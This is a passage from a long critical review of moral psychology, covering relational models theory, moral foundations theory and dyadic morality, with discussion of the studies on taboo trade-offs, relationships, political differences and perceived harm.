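Favre and Sornette (2016), in *Forms of social relationships in distinct cultural settings*, argue that every culture allows all four models and restricts only the acceptable ways of carrying them out. Equality matching, for example, can mean equal treatment, equal opportunity or equal results. Earlier researchers had only partial success in matching particular models to particular types of society. They had expected strict hierarchies to favor communal sharing and authority ranking.

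People can therefore share a model and still disagree completely about a case. According to Fiske and Tetlock, most Americans accept that they should protect their fellow beings from harm, but they argue bitterly over whether an owl or a two-month-old fetus counts as a fellow being. So a full description of a society's morality would need all the implementation rules as well as the four models. These rules vary from place to place, change over time and leave many cases unclear.

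### Taboo trade-offs

Fiske and Tetlock define a taboo trade-off as a comparison or transaction that violates people's sense of what a relationship is. People can usually weigh options within one model, such as two investments or two claims to seniority. In Fiske's theory, however, no higher-level model governs choices between the four models, and people resent being asked to value something that belongs to one model in the terms of another. For example, if someone offered you a million dollars for your daughter, you would not negotiate the price, and even considering the offer would suggest that you were not really a parent to her.

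Fiske and Tetlock predicted that people's reactions to a trade-off would depend on its direction. Putting a price on something communal should cause the most outrage, while treating a customer like family might even seem nice. They also expected officials who cannot avoid such choices to hide them, delay them or pass them to someone else. At the time they had only pilot data on people's reactions. The theory fits a later study by Jeremy Ginges and colleagues, in which adding money to proposed compromises over the Israeli–Palestinian conflict made some participants more opposed to them.

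Taboo trade-offs matter to the dispute over monism because Rai and Fiske's theory is monist about the purpose of morality, which is to regulate relationships, but pluralist about the motives that serve it. If every motive came down to a single quantity such as harm, a large enough benefit should make up for any loss. But outrage at an offer does not prove that no such quantity exists. A harm theorist can say that the offer is itself an injury because it treats the daughter as goods. People also regularly choose between a higher salary and more time with their children, so they must have some way of comparing the two, even if they would be ashamed to name a price.

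### Tests of relational context

Most experiments on moral judgment have involved strangers, but everyday conflicts, including many posted on Reddit, are usually between people who know each other. Simpson, Laham and Fiske (2016) tested the four motives directly in *Wrongness in different relationships*. They chose siblings to represent Unity, a student and a professor for Hierarchy, housemates for Equality, and a customer and a salesperson for Proportionality, after a pilot group had mostly classified the pairs this way. In their first study, 93 Americans rated how wrong 24 acts would be in each relationship. As predicted, participants rated hurtful and disloyal acts as most wrong between siblings, unfair acts as least wrong between siblings, and disrespect as most wrong from a student to a professor.

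These patterns were much weaker in the second study, in which each of 254 people judged only one relationship. Disloyalty was still worst between siblings, but the effect size (partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1) fell from 0.62 to 0.02. Part of the drop comes from the design, because comparing ratings by the same person removes differences in how harshly people judge in general. The predicted patterns for hurtful acts and disrespect were no longer statistically reliable. The third study, with 97 people and a new set of acts, included physical harm, which participants judged least wrong between siblings. Participants did not judge impure acts worst between siblings in any of the three studies, although Rai and Fiske had made purity part of Unity. Overall, people took the relationship into account, but often not in the way the theory predicted.

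In *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments* (2021), Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues measured what people expect of relationships separately from what they condemn. A sample of 423 Americans, representative by age, race and gender, rated how far 20 relationships should involve care, hierarchy, reciprocity and mating. The maximum rating was 100, and the averages included 92 for care and 95 for mating between romantic partners, 87 for reciprocity between housemates, and 85 for hierarchy between a boss and employee. Another 1,320 Americans then judged 12 everyday acts, such as walking away from someone who is crying, in one of ten relationships. The first group's expectations accounted for 63 percent of the variation in the second group's average judgments. As a single predictor, expectations explained 30 percent of the variation in wrongness, compared with 8 percent for how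 likely people thought the act was in real life. Genetic relatedness, closeness and interdependence did not reliably predict the judgments.

This is good evidence that relationships matter, but it isn't direct evidence for Fiske's four models. Earp and colleagues adapted their list from the psychologist Daphne Bugental. Care and hierarchy on their list resemble Fiske's communal sharing and authority ranking, but mating has no model of its own in Fiske's theory, which treats sex as one way people create a communal bond. Their list also has no separate category for market pricing, and customers and sellers ended up in the same cluster as housemates.

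For each of the four expectations, Earp and colleagues checked whether relationships that differed more in what people expected also differed more in what people condemned. The correlation was 0.69 for mating, 0.50 for care and 0.29 for hierarchy, but −0.10 for reciprocity, which was indistinguishable from zero. They suspect that "reciprocity" mixed the strict repayment people expect from strangers with the way friends respond to each other's needs. Fiske's theory already separates these, so the lack of correlation for reciprocity may support his categories, but confirming this would require repeating the study with the two kinds measured separately.

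*Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?* (2025), published in *Behavioral Sciences*, asked participants to imagine that they were the ones wronged. In the first study, 454 Chinese adults judged eight acts by a parent, a superior, a colleague or a salesperson. They were most lenient towards parents and harshest towards salespeople. In the second study, 236 Chinese students judged the acts from Simpson and colleagues. They were also most lenient towards parents, but average ratings ranged only from 5.37 for parents to 5.61 for superiors on a seven-point scale. The third study compared 301 Chinese and 273 American participants. The relationship made more difference to the Chinese, who judged superiors, colleagues and salespeople more strictly than the Americans did, and parents less strictly.

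Leniency towards parents only weakly supports Fiske's theory, because affection or filial piety could explain it without four models. The third study's figures also need checking, because the confidence interval for its main comparison, −0.34 to −0.13, is the same as the second study's, even though one study used a scale from 1 to 7 and the other a scale from 1 to 100.

The largest study, *The conceptual structure of human relationships across modern and historical cultures* (Cheng, Popal and colleagues, 2025), examined relationships rather than morality. It collected data from 20,427 people, most of them in 19 countries and regions. Americans rated 159 relationships on 30 features drawn from earlier theories, including Fiske's. Five dimensions captured 82 percent of the variation: how formal a relationship is, how close and active it is, how friendly it is, whether the parties exchange concrete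 things such as money or intangible ones such as love, and how equal they are. The relationships fell into hostile, private and public categories. When participants sorted the relationships themselves, the private category split into family, romance and friendship, and the public one into transactions and power. The five dimensions and three categories also appeared in the other regions and among 229 members of the Mosuo, a matrilineal farming people in southwestern China.

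Transactions look like market pricing and power looks like authority ranking, while family, romance and friendship could all be forms of communal sharing. Equality matching has no category of its own. Fiske also treats the models as discrete categories, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that people place relationships on a continuum from equal to unequal. When Cheng and colleagues tested how well each theory's features predicted people's ratings of the remaining features, their five dimensions beat 15 earlier theories in 17 of the 19 regions. Fiske's theory ranked in the top five in only five regions.

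That comparison favors the five dimensions somewhat, since Cheng and colleagues had derived them as the best summary of such ratings. It also tests something slightly different from Fiske's theory, whose models apply to parts of a relationship. A couple might share food freely, take turns washing up, and defer to whichever of them knows more about cars. A single rating of "wife and husband" averages over these parts. Cheng and colleagues note that people's ideas about relationships may differ from how relationships actually work.

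### Strangers and solitary wrongs

Relational models theory derives duties from relationships, so it has difficulty explaining why many people think that anyone who sees a stranger drowning should help. Rai and Fiske predict moral indifference where people perceive no relationship, and some real cases fit this prediction. Hopi adults interviewed in the mid-20th century let children hurt captured birds and did not mind, though they knew the birds suffered. Young Ilongot men in the Philippines once took the heads of strangers to relieve their grief, and their community honored them for it. These cases show that people can be indifferent to outsiders, but they don't explain why so many people are not.

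One reply is that people can extend a model to everyone. Rai and Fiske suggest that soldiers who feel some communal bond with all human beings may be traumatized by killing an enemy. But if every duty to a stranger counts as evidence of a hidden bond, no duty to a stranger could count against the theory. Earp and colleagues offer a better reply by treating strangers as having a minimal relationship with minimal duties, such as rescuing someone when it is easy to do so. They measure expectations separately, so they can check whether people who expect more of strangers also condemn them more for doing nothing. They also cite research in which people in Mysore, in southern India, expected care from a wider range of people, including strangers, than people in New Haven did.

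A result from Simpson and colleagues' second study counts against the claim of indifference. In that study, 43 participants were told nothing about how the people in each story were related. Their judgments of hurtful acts did not differ reliably from those of participants told about siblings, housemates or the other pairs. They may have imagined a relationship, but they evidently did not need to be given one to judge hurtful acts wrong.

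Wrongs that involve nobody else are harder for the theory to explain, such as drinking oneself into a stupor every night or, in Haidt's story, having sex with a dead chicken. Rai and Fiske can argue that such an act pollutes the group, or that it disobeys a god or an ancestor with whom believers have a relationship. Laziness and lack of self-control also make someone a worse friend or colleague, which could be why people regard them as vices even in private. Simpson and colleagues' results on purity don't settle the matter, because all the acts they studied took place between two people. A better test would vary who commits the solitary act. If people condemn it because it pollutes their group, they should mind much more when a member of the group does it than when a foreigner they will never meet does.

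## Moral foundations theory (from 2004)

Jonathan Haidt had worked with both Shweder and Fiske and wanted a single theory that covered what both of theirs explained. The three ethics and the four relational models did not combine neatly, because Shweder had classified the reasons people give and Fiske had classified their relationships. So Haidt started again with Craig Joseph, a psychologist who studied how ideas of virtue vary between cultures. In *Intuitive ethics*, Haidt and Joseph (2004) looked for the kinds of social event that people everywhere are ready to approve or disapprove of immediately.

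Haidt and Joseph started from five works. Two, including Fiske's, described what all societies share; two, including one by Shweder's group, described how values differ; and one, by the primatologist Frans de Waal, described the beginnings of morality in other primates. Haidt and Joseph listed the situations that, according to each work, people or chimpanzees react to as good or bad, and counted how many of the works mentioned each situation. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all five. Purity did not, but they added it as a fourth based on their own and others' research, because so much religious law regulates food, sex, menstruation and corpses. They mentioned loyalty to one's group only in a footnote, as the best candidate for a fifth.

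Later accounts are simpler. In *Moral Foundations Theory*, Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013) credit the 2004 paper with all five foundations, which they now call care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (or purity). They compare the foundations to the five taste receptors, which very different cuisines around the world all cater to.

The tally is weak evidence for pluralism. Two of the five voters were the theorists whose ideas Haidt wanted to integrate, so the votes were not very independent of his project. A vote also shows only that a scholar listed a topic, and monists already accept that moral rules cover many topics. Zhang and colleagues note that the list began as theoretical speculation and that researchers only later tested it with questionnaires and interviews.

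### The four claims

Graham and colleagues summarize the theory in four claims and say that psychologists should abandon it if any of the claims proves false.

Nativism is the claim that the moral mind has a "first draft", organized before experience. Graham and colleagues illustrate it with an experiment that Susan Mineka and Michael Cook published in 1988. Young rhesus monkeys with no fear of snakes watched a video of an adult monkey reacting in terror, either to a toy snake or to plastic flowers. A single viewing taught them to fear the snake but not the flowers. The monkeys were born with a readiness to learn a fear of snakes, rather than with the fear itself. Graham and colleagues suspect that children are similarly ready to learn revenge, and much less ready to learn to love their enemies, even after twenty years of weekly church.

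Culture then shapes how these innate foundations develop. A girl in a traditional Hindu household bows to elders, guests and gods so often that as an adult she will start to bow when she meets a respected politician. A girl from a secular American home may never acquire the habit or the feeling that goes with it, although she began with the same readiness. Graham and colleagues compare the foundations to five stone platforms found at each of a hundred identical sites around the world. People at one site build a tall temple on a single platform, and people at another build a palace across all five. A list of foundations, like Fiske's list of models, is therefore of very little use for predicting what a particular society forbids.

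The claim about intuition comes from a model Haidt published in 2001. In this model, a moral judgment usually comes as a sudden feeling, and the person has no access to the steps that produced it. Reasoning mostly follows, and serves mainly to defend the judgment to other people. The psychologist Darcia Narvaez objected that intuition and deliberation alternate in guiding judgment, and that experts often begin by deliberating about things that later become automatic. Graham and colleagues conceded that they had paid too much attention to the initial, rapid judgment. Narvaez's point also means that speed alone cannot show that a reaction is inborn, since it may just be well practised.

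The last claim, pluralism, rests on an argument from evolution. Our ancestors faced several social problems repeatedly, and natural selection tends to produce specialized solutions. The body, for instance, has no general-purpose organ of digestion. The table lists the problem behind each foundation, the events that originally triggered it, and some that trigger it today.

| Foundation | Problem for our ancestors | Original trigger | Present-day trigger |
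|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting dependent children | Distress or need in one's own child | Baby seals, cartoon characters |
| Fairness | Gaining from two-way partnerships | Cheating, cooperation, deception | Marital fidelity, a vending machine that keeps the money |
| Loyalty | Forming cohesive coalitions | A threat or challenge to the group | Sports teams, nations |
| Authority | Getting on well within a hierarchy | Signs of high and low rank | Bosses, respected professionals |
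| Purity | Avoiding infectious disease | Waste products, diseased people | Immigration, sex that people regard as deviant |

Mothers who quickly noticed their children's distress raised more of them to adulthood, so selection favored a sensitive detector. The same detector now responds to a seal pup on television. The evolutionary argument makes it plausible that there are several such detectors, but it cannot establish how many, because one adaptation often serves several purposes, as when people use the same hands to climb, groom and throw.

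### Five criteria, and how many foundations they allow

In 2007 Haidt's group offered a thousand dollars to anyone who could demonstrate another foundation or show that one of the five should be removed. Nobody won the full prize, which required both a theoretical case and data, but three entries won half of it. John Jost proposed liberty, Elizabeth Shulman and Andrew Mastronarde proposed a concern about waste, and the anthropologist Polly Wiessner proposed ownership, which she had found to be an issue even among the !Kung foragers she studied.

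Critics still complained that the list was arbitrary, so in 2013 Graham and colleagues set out five criteria for a foundation:

1. People condemn violations even when they are not affected themselves, for example in gossip.
2. Violations provoke fast, automatic feelings.
3. The concern is widespread across cultures, though it need not be universal.
4. There is evidence that people are innately prepared for it, such as signs of it in other primates or in children too young to have learned it.
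5. An existing evolutionary theory explains how it benefited those who had it.

Care meets all five criteria. Children condemn hitting on the playground, and pictures of cruelty provoke quick emotional reactions. Attachment between parents and children appears across cultures. Other primates show empathy, and human infants prefer puppets that help to puppets that hurt. Kin selection explains why a readiness to look after one's young would spread.

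Liberty, meaning resentment of bullies and tyrants, is harder to classify. People angrily condemn those who dominate others, and this resentment is widespread. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm found that hunter-gatherers generally stop would-be alpha males from taking over. But Boehm describes the methods they use as cultural, and Graham and colleagues cite no evidence from infants or other primates that people are innately prepared to resent domination. They left liberty as a strong candidate. They also used Boehm's findings as evidence for authority, a foundation that conflicts with liberty, because people would not have to keep suppressing hierarchy if they had no tendency towards it.

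If liberty was left off the list because it was weak on the fourth criterion, authority and purity should have been left off too. Graham and colleagues reported that nobody had yet found a response to authority in infants, or any precursor of purity in infants or other primates. In 2018, Margoni, Baillargeon and Surian partly filled the gap for authority. They reported that 21-month-olds expected characters to keep obeying a leader who had left the scene, but had no such expectation about a bully. This is evidence for authority, and perhaps for liberty as well.

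The criteria also do not determine how finely to divide the moral domain. Graham and colleagues thought equality might well be innate, but they rejected it as a foundation because, in their view, fairness already covered it. So a candidate must also be distinct from the foundations already on the list, but they gave no rule for how distinct. One member of the group, Ravi Iyer, wondered whether loyalty and authority were really a single concern about putting the group first. Another researcher suggested dividing purity into food and sex. The five criteria cannot settle either question, because "purity" and "sexual purity" could both meet them.

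Graham and colleagues do not commit to an exact number of foundations. They compare foundations to planets: millions of objects orbit the sun, but astronomers reserve the name for the most important ones. Borrowing numbers from Isaiah Berlin, they write that there may be "74, or perhaps 122, or 27, or maybe only 5" foundations, but certainly more than one. But the criteria do not establish that there is more than one. A monist could agree that people everywhere gossip about traitors and feel instant rage at them, and add that they do so because betrayal gets people hurt. Only the fourth and fifth criteria bear on whether loyalty has its own mechanism, and loyalty could have evolutionary benefits even if it came from a general sensitivity to harm.

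### The dispute over modules

In 2004 Haidt and Joseph suggested that moral intuitions come from a few evolved modules, which they described as little bits of programming that respond quickly to particular triggers. This part of the theory drew the sharpest criticism. In 2011 Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland argued that claims about innate modules are hand waving unless they at least agree with findings in genetics, neurobiology and developmental psychology, and that Haidt's did not. They also thought the choice of five foundations looked contrived, and offered industry and modesty as equally good candidates. Narvaez asked for physiological evidence and said that the cerebral cortex, unlike the older regions beneath it, does not contain modules.

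Graham and colleagues accepted the demand for evidence from child development but rejected the demand for evidence from genes and brain circuits. They pointed out that nobody could find a set of genes that explained even 5 percent of the variation in height, so it was unreasonable to expect genes for loyalty. That comparison is now out of date, because by 2022 geneticists had identified about 12,000 variants that together account for some 40 percent of the variation in height among people of European ancestry. Their point still holds, though, because thousands of variants with tiny effects are very different from a single gene for being tall, and a readiness to learn loyalty could also depend on many small genetic effects.

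Their other reply was to weaken the notion of a module. Following the anthropologist Dan Sperber, Graham and colleagues propose that children are born with "learning modules", templates that generate more specific modules as they grow up. The Hindu girl's bowing is one of these acquired modules. Each foundation is a set of such mechanisms working together, and need not have its own place in the brain or its own bodily signature. They say that readers who dislike talk of modules can drop it, as long as they accept the first draft. Haidt and Joseph had already hedged in the title of a 2007 chapter about how five sets of innate intuitions guide the development of virtues, "and perhaps even modules".

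The reply meets the objection but makes the theory harder to test. A fixed module with its own circuit would make several risky predictions. Damage to the circuit should abolish one kind of moral judgment and spare the rest, every normal person should have the module, and its bodily signs should not accompany other kinds of judgment. The revised theory makes none of these predictions. In a study of facial muscles by Cannon and colleagues, the movement associated with disgust was strongest for violations of purity and second strongest for unfairness. That overlap would be hard for a strict modularist to explain, but it fits easily with overlapping, learned specializations. The revised theory can also accommodate cultures where a foundation seems to be missing, since culture may have suppressed it. And because almost anything can be a present-day trigger, researchers can usually assign a new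 moral concern to some foundation after the fact. For example, Haidt and Joseph's modern examples for purity in 2004 were taboo ideas such as communism and racism, but by 2013 the examples were immigration and deviant sexuality.

The claim about readiness to learn remains testable. If the first draft contains a loyalty foundation, children should learn a new rule against deserting the group faster than an equally simple rule unrelated to any foundation, and should keep following it longer after adults stop enforcing it. Such a result would be the moral counterpart of the one with snakes and flowers. Graham and colleagues offer revenge and love of enemies as a probable example but cite no experiment of this kind. The infant studies they cite show early preferences, mostly about helping, sharing and group membership, but do not test readiness to learn particular rules.

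### Liberals and conservatives

The theory is best known for its application to politics. Haidt and Graham (2007), in *When morality opposes justice*, proposed that justice makes up half of the moral world for American liberals but only a fifth of it for conservatives, who have moral concerns that liberals do not recognize as moral. Care and fairness later became known as the "individualizing" foundations, because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity as the "binding" foundations, because they tie people into groups and roles. The hypothesis was that liberals rely mainly on the individualizing foundations, while conservatives rely on all five about equally.

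Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, tested this in four studies. In the first, 1,613 visitors to a research website rated the relevance of 15 considerations, such as whether someone "was denied his or her rights", to their decisions about whether something was right or wrong. In the second, 2,212 Americans did a longer version of this task, rated their agreement with specific moral statements, or both. In the third, visitors to another website said how much money they would want to do various unpleasant things, including kicking a dog in the head (care), renouncing their citizenship (loyalty) and getting a blood transfusion from a child molester (purity). The options ran from nothing to a million dollars, or "never for any amount of money". The analysis covered the 6,619 people who placed themselves on the scale from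 liberal to conservative.

The table shows how strongly politics predicted each score in the second and third studies, after adjusting for age, gender, education and either income or religious attendance. A coefficient of 0.5 means that someone one standard deviation more conservative scored half a standard deviation higher. Negative coefficients mean that liberals scored higher.

| Foundation | Relevance ratings | Moral statements | Money to violate it |
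|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.27 | −0.32 | 0.06 |
| Fairness | −0.36 | −0.43 | 0.07 |
| Loyalty | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Authority | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Purity | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

The results for the binding foundations matched the predictions throughout. The results for care and fairness did not, because conservatives were very slightly less willing than liberals to violate these foundations for money. Graham, Haidt and Nosek suggest that conservatives dislike trading off any moral rule, which would have raised all their scores. This may be right, but they thought of the explanation after seeing the result.

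The large coefficient for loyalty also calls for caution. The four loyalty statements in the second study were only weakly related to one another (their internal consistency was 0.24, where researchers usually want at least 0.7), and the statistical model estimates how politics relates to an idealized score free of such noise. One of the four statements was about whether the government should put its own nation's well-being first even at other nations' expense. That is as much a political opinion as a moral intuition, so one would expect politics to predict it.

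For the fourth study, they counted words in 69 sermons from Unitarian churches, which are liberal, and 34 from Southern Baptist churches, which are conservative. Words for authority made up 0.98 percent of the Baptist sermons and 0.46 percent of the Unitarian ones. Unitarians used more words for care and fairness, as predicted, but they also used more than twice as many words for loyalty. Raters who did not know where the passages came from then read 23 of the most telling words in context and found that Unitarians often used words like "group" and "individual" to reject group loyalty. After this correction, all five differences were in the predicted direction, ranging from 0.41 standard deviations for loyalty to 1.82 for care. One advantage of the sermons is that they were not written for psychological research. But Baptists and Unitarians also differ in theology, and preachers who believe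 in original sin will say "sin" more often regardless of their congregations' politics.

None of the first three studies used a representative sample, and the participants in the third had chosen to take a survey about what they would do for a million dollars. A later meta-analysis, *Moral foundations and political orientation* (2021), by Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, combined 89 samples totaling 33,804 participants, and separately analyzed 192,870 people from the website that Haidt's group runs. It confirmed the basic differences between liberals and conservatives. However, the effects were larger on the website than elsewhere, possibly because people who seek out such a site care more about politics. The pattern also varied between countries and between Black and white respondents, and depended on whether researchers asked about social or economic conservatism. Because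 most of the samples came from the United States, Castilla-Estévez carried out a separate meta-analysis of studies from other countries, *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA*.

It is less clear whether politics reflects different *intuitions*. The theory holds that people cannot observe what produces their judgments, yet most of this evidence consists of people reporting what they consider relevant. Graham, Haidt and Nosek call these relevance ratings "self-theories". When Graham used brain responses and other indirect measures, liberals reacted more strongly to violations of loyalty, authority and purity than their stated opinions suggested. Wright and Baril found that conservatives cared less about these three foundations when distracted or mentally tired, but two large attempts to repeat that result failed. It is also uncertain whether moral foundations shape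 politics or politics shapes moral foundations. In 2019 Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith followed the same people over time and found that their politics predicted later changes in their moral foundations better than the reverse.

The political findings only partly support pluralism. They show that liberals and conservatives differ on two sets of concerns, which is compatible with five foundations but does not require five. A harm theorist can also accept these findings and argue that conservatives see victims that liberals do not, such as a nation betrayed by its citizens.

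### The missing concern for equality

Ronnie Janoff-Bulman, Sana Sheikh and Nate Carnes objected that the theory had left out social justice. They sorted moral motives by whether they restrain people from doing wrong or move them to do good, and by whether they concern oneself, another person or one's group. This gives six kinds of motive. Loyalty, authority and purity all fall mainly under one kind, restraint on behalf of the group. No foundation covered the motive to provide for the group, which Janoff-Bulman and Carnes identified with a shared responsibility for everyone's welfare. They argued that liberals also have a binding, group-minded morality, which Haidt had missed because he looked only for the conservative kind.

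Graham and colleagues replied that social justice is mostly about the members of a group rather than the group itself. They thought that if their theory lacked a group-focused kind of fairness, the missing kind was vigilance against free-riders, which they expected to matter more to conservatives. By then they had already redefined fairness once. According to their note, reproduced in Outside the Beltway's *Why Moral Persuasion is So Hard*, fairness originally included equality, but in 2011 they recast it as proportionality, the idea that people should get what they deserve. In the 2013 chapter they treated equality as a special case of proportionality, in which people who contribute equally should share equally. That does not cover someone who wants equal shares for people who contributed unequally, for instance because some were too ill to work.

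The change also complicates the political findings. Iyer had pointed out that the group's fairness questions were mostly about equality, so the 2009 studies showed that liberals care more about equality and rights, but not that they care more about people getting what they deserve.

Ten years later, in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues conceded that critics had "rightly" faulted the theory for leaving out equality, citing Janoff-Bulman and Carnes. They split fairness into equality and proportionality, making six foundations, and supported the split with questionnaire data from 25 populations. They stressed that the two are not opposite ends of one scale, since a person may want both merit rewarded and a more equal society. Rai and Fiske had drawn the same distinction in 2011, between their motives of Equality and Proportionality.

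This answers the complaint about equality better than the complaint about social justice. Wanting equal shares is different from feeling responsible for the welfare of one's whole community. A village that feeds its disabled members from a common store gives them far more than they contribute through work, and may give them more than an equal share of the food. The motive that Janoff-Bulman and Carnes say the theory lacks would explain why the villagers think they ought to do this. The nearest match among the six foundations is probably care, which the theory classes as a concern for individuals.

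## Dyadic morality, the theory that wrongness is perceived harm (from 2012)

Kurt Gray, who denies that Haidt's moral foundations are separate mechanisms, came to morality through research on how people decide whether something has a mind. In 2007 Gray, Heather Gray and Daniel Wegner published a survey in which more than 2,000 people compared thirteen characters, two at a time, on abilities such as feeling pain and making plans. The characters included a man, a baby, a dog, a dead woman, a robot and God. The answers varied along two dimensions, agency and experience. Agency is the capacity to think and act, which includes self-control, memory and planning. Experience is the capacity to feel, which includes hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. People saw adults as having a lot of both, babies and dogs as having mostly experience, and God as having mostly agency.

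Each dimension goes with a moral role. People blame those who have agency and want to protect those who have experience. Hardly anyone condemns a one-year-old for squashing an ant, because the child can't plan much and the ant doesn't seem to feel much. Gray and Wegner (2009) found that the two roles tend to exclude each other, which they called moral typecasting. In seven studies, people saw those who do good or evil as less vulnerable to having it done to them, and those who receive good or evil as less capable of doing it. As a result, people were willing to inflict more pain on someone who does good than on someone who does nothing.

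In 2012 Gray, Liane Young and Adam Waytz turned these findings into a theory of morality. They proposed that people understand every wrong through one template, the moral dyad, in which an intentional agent causes a vulnerable patient to suffer. They meant the template to cover even wrongs that look harmless, since the suffering could be bodily, emotional or even spiritual. On this theory, anyone who condemned the woman with the flag must have sensed a victim, even if they couldn't name one to the interviewer.

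In one of the commentaries published with the paper, *Is Anything Sacred Anymore?*, Ditto, Liu and Wojcik (2012) admired its boldness but thought its most interesting claims were "almost assuredly wrong". Many people, they noted, refuse to push one large man off a footbridge to stop a train that will otherwise kill five workmen. These people think the right choice is the one that leaves more people dead, which is strange if morality is about harm. Schein and Gray later replied that seeing harm is different from counting deaths. Pushing a man to his death is about as clear a case as possible of an agent damaging a patient, and they think people's intuition against pushing him is a reaction to that harm. This seems to me a good answer, though it means that the theory is not about how much suffering people expect overall.

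Ditto and colleagues' other main example is harder to settle. Early in 2012 the Obama administration required church-affiliated universities and hospitals to include free contraception in their employees' health insurance, and then moved the cost to the insurance companies. Nobody had to use contraception and the institutions no longer had to pay for it, but conservatives remained outraged. Ditto and colleagues concluded that the conservatives were defending a sacred principle, not preventing harm. Yet their commentary opens with a speech in which John Boehner, the Speaker of the House, said that the rule "harms some of our nation's most vital institutions". Gray would take Boehner at his word. Ditto and colleagues think that people often feel that something is wrong first and then construct a harm to fit.

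Pizarro and Tannenbaum, in *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy*, liked the theory's simplicity but doubted that it could cover several recent findings. In one difficult case, a 2011 experiment by Tannenbaum and two other colleagues, people thought that beating a woman was a worse act than beating a cat, but that the man who beat the cat was the worse person. Schein and Gray argue that this is because people judge character by how much harm someone seems capable of. In support, they note that participants expected the cat-beater to enjoy others' suffering more and to be less likely to help the homeless.

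### The 2018 version

Schein and Gray admitted that the early claims had "outpaced the evidence", and in 2018 they published a more careful version, in which condemnation grows with the violation of a norm, negative feeling, and perceived harm. Giving a stranger a million dollars violates people's expectations but doesn't upset anyone. An adult who spits in their own soup before eating it violates a norm and disgusts the other diners, but Schein and Gray think this lacks the force of a moral wrong because it hurts nobody. Like Turiel, they use harm to distinguish moral rules from conventions.

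Dyadic morality defines harm more narrowly than everyday usage does by requiring an intentional agent, which rules out earthquakes, but more broadly by letting the patient be anything that seems vulnerable, including an animal, a soul, a future generation or the social order. An act seems wrong to the extent that the judge sees harm in it, usually at a glance. This depends on how clearly the judge perceives an agent who can plan, a patient who can suffer, and a causal link between them. For example, people blame a drug company less for a price rise if it sells the drug to an intermediary that then raises the price, because the causal link is less clear.

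Schein and Gray accept that people hold many moral values, and say that critics have misread the theory as denying this. They compare moral foundations to genres of music, which are useful for describing variety but do not each have their own mechanism in the listener's head. They calculate that five kinds of agent, twenty kinds of act and fifteen kinds of patient would allow people to perceive 1,500 kinds of harm. A society may therefore moralize chastity, patriotism or, in some circumstances, punctuality, depending on what its members think can hurt whom. But Schein and Gray claim that a single process underlies all of these judgments. They think people compare an act with the dyad as they compare an animal with their idea of a typical bird, and they don't claim that the brain has a module for harm. Gray and Pratt (2025) defend the same combination of one harm-based moral mind and many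 cultural values in *Morality in our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, a review in the *Annual Review of Psychology*.

The 2018 version is less strictly monist than the original. If two acts seem equally harmful but one is a betrayal, which violates a stronger norm and makes people angrier, the theory is now consistent with people condemning the betrayal more. It therefore no longer implies that perceived harm will account for everything that ratings of disloyalty or impurity can predict. It is still monist in holding that people typically have to see some harm before they treat an act as a moral matter. Schein and Gray allow exceptions, but expect them to be rare and unstable, and to take effortful reasoning to maintain.

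### From harm to wrongness and back

The theory describes two processes that run in opposite directions. In dyadic comparison, the more harmful an act seems, the more wrong it seems. People identify a robin as a bird faster and more confidently than an ostrich because the robin is closer to their template of a bird. Murder is similarly close to their template of an immoral act. In dyadic completion, judging that an act is wrong makes people see whichever parts of the dyad are missing. After a natural disaster, they look for someone to blame, sometimes God. In an experiment by Mark Alicke, people held a driver more responsible for a crash if he was speeding home to hide cocaine than if he was speeding for a more innocent reason. Completion should also lead people to see a victim when they condemn an act that has no obvious one.

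The two processes form a loop. Smoking was once mostly a matter of taste. When people learned that secondhand smoke could hurt children, smoking began to seem wrong, which made it seem more harmful, and so on. Schein and Gray think the loop helps to explain why political opponents who start with only a small difference in how much harm they see drift further apart.

Haidt had suggested that people who condemn strange but harmless acts invent a harm afterwards to justify themselves. Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward tested this in 2014 by asking participants to rate the wrongness and harmfulness of acts that were clearly harmful, such as murder, clearly harmless, such as taking the bus, or offensive but apparently harmless, such as rubbing feces on a Bible. Half of the participants had plenty of time and were told to think carefully, while the other half had to answer quickly from the gut. The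 hurried participants reported more harm, although they should have reported less if the harms were excuses that took time to think up.

Further experiments in the same series tested whether offensive acts affect unrelated judgments. After brief exposure to acts such as desecrating a Bible, people saw more suffering in pictures of children, but not more boredom. After reading about someone burning a flag or having sex with a store-bought chicken, they thought that unrelated injuries looked more painful, but did not find Chinese characters any more unpleasant. The offensive acts evidently made people think of suffering in particular, rather than just putting them in a bad mood.

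These results are strong evidence against the idea that harm is only a slow, deliberate excuse, but they don't show that harm comes first. People could condemn the act with the Bible because it is sacrilege and see a victim a moment later, well before a hurried participant has finished answering. Ditto and colleagues describe such a process, moral coherence, in which feelings, beliefs and judgments adjust to one another until they are consistent. On their account, completion is real but can follow from intuitions unrelated to harm.

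### Seven studies of liberals and conservatives

In 2015 Schein and Gray challenged moral foundations theory on its best-known subject, politics. They reported seven studies and summarized the argument in *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, a post on the Society for Personality and Social Psychology blog. They argued that liberals and conservatives compare acts with the same template but see harm in different places. Many conservatives really believe that same-sex marriage sends people to hell, and someone who believed that would hardly need a separate purity foundation to oppose it.

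In one study, 100 people wrote down the first morally wrong act that came to mind. More than 90 percent of the answers, including murder, stealing, adultery and abuse, fit the dyad, and this was true for both liberals and conservatives. But adultery is also a betrayal and stealing is also unfair, so a pluralist could claim many of the same answers. The result may also reveal less about judgment than it seems to. *Representations of moral violations* distinguishes what people store in a category from how they decide whether something new belongs in it. Murder could be the best-known wrong even if people used several tests to recognize wrongs.

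Another study measured how quickly participants sorted 60 acts by whether they were immoral, harmful or unpleasant. They recognized murder and rape as harmful in about 600 milliseconds, adultery and abuse in about 700, lying and prostitution in about 800, and gossip and disrespect in about 850. Their judgments of immorality followed the same order, even after Schein and Gray controlled for unpleasantness, and people answered questions about harm at least as quickly as questions about immorality. One would expect these results if seeing harm feeds into moral judgment, but also if people simply recognize the worst acts fastest, whatever makes them bad.

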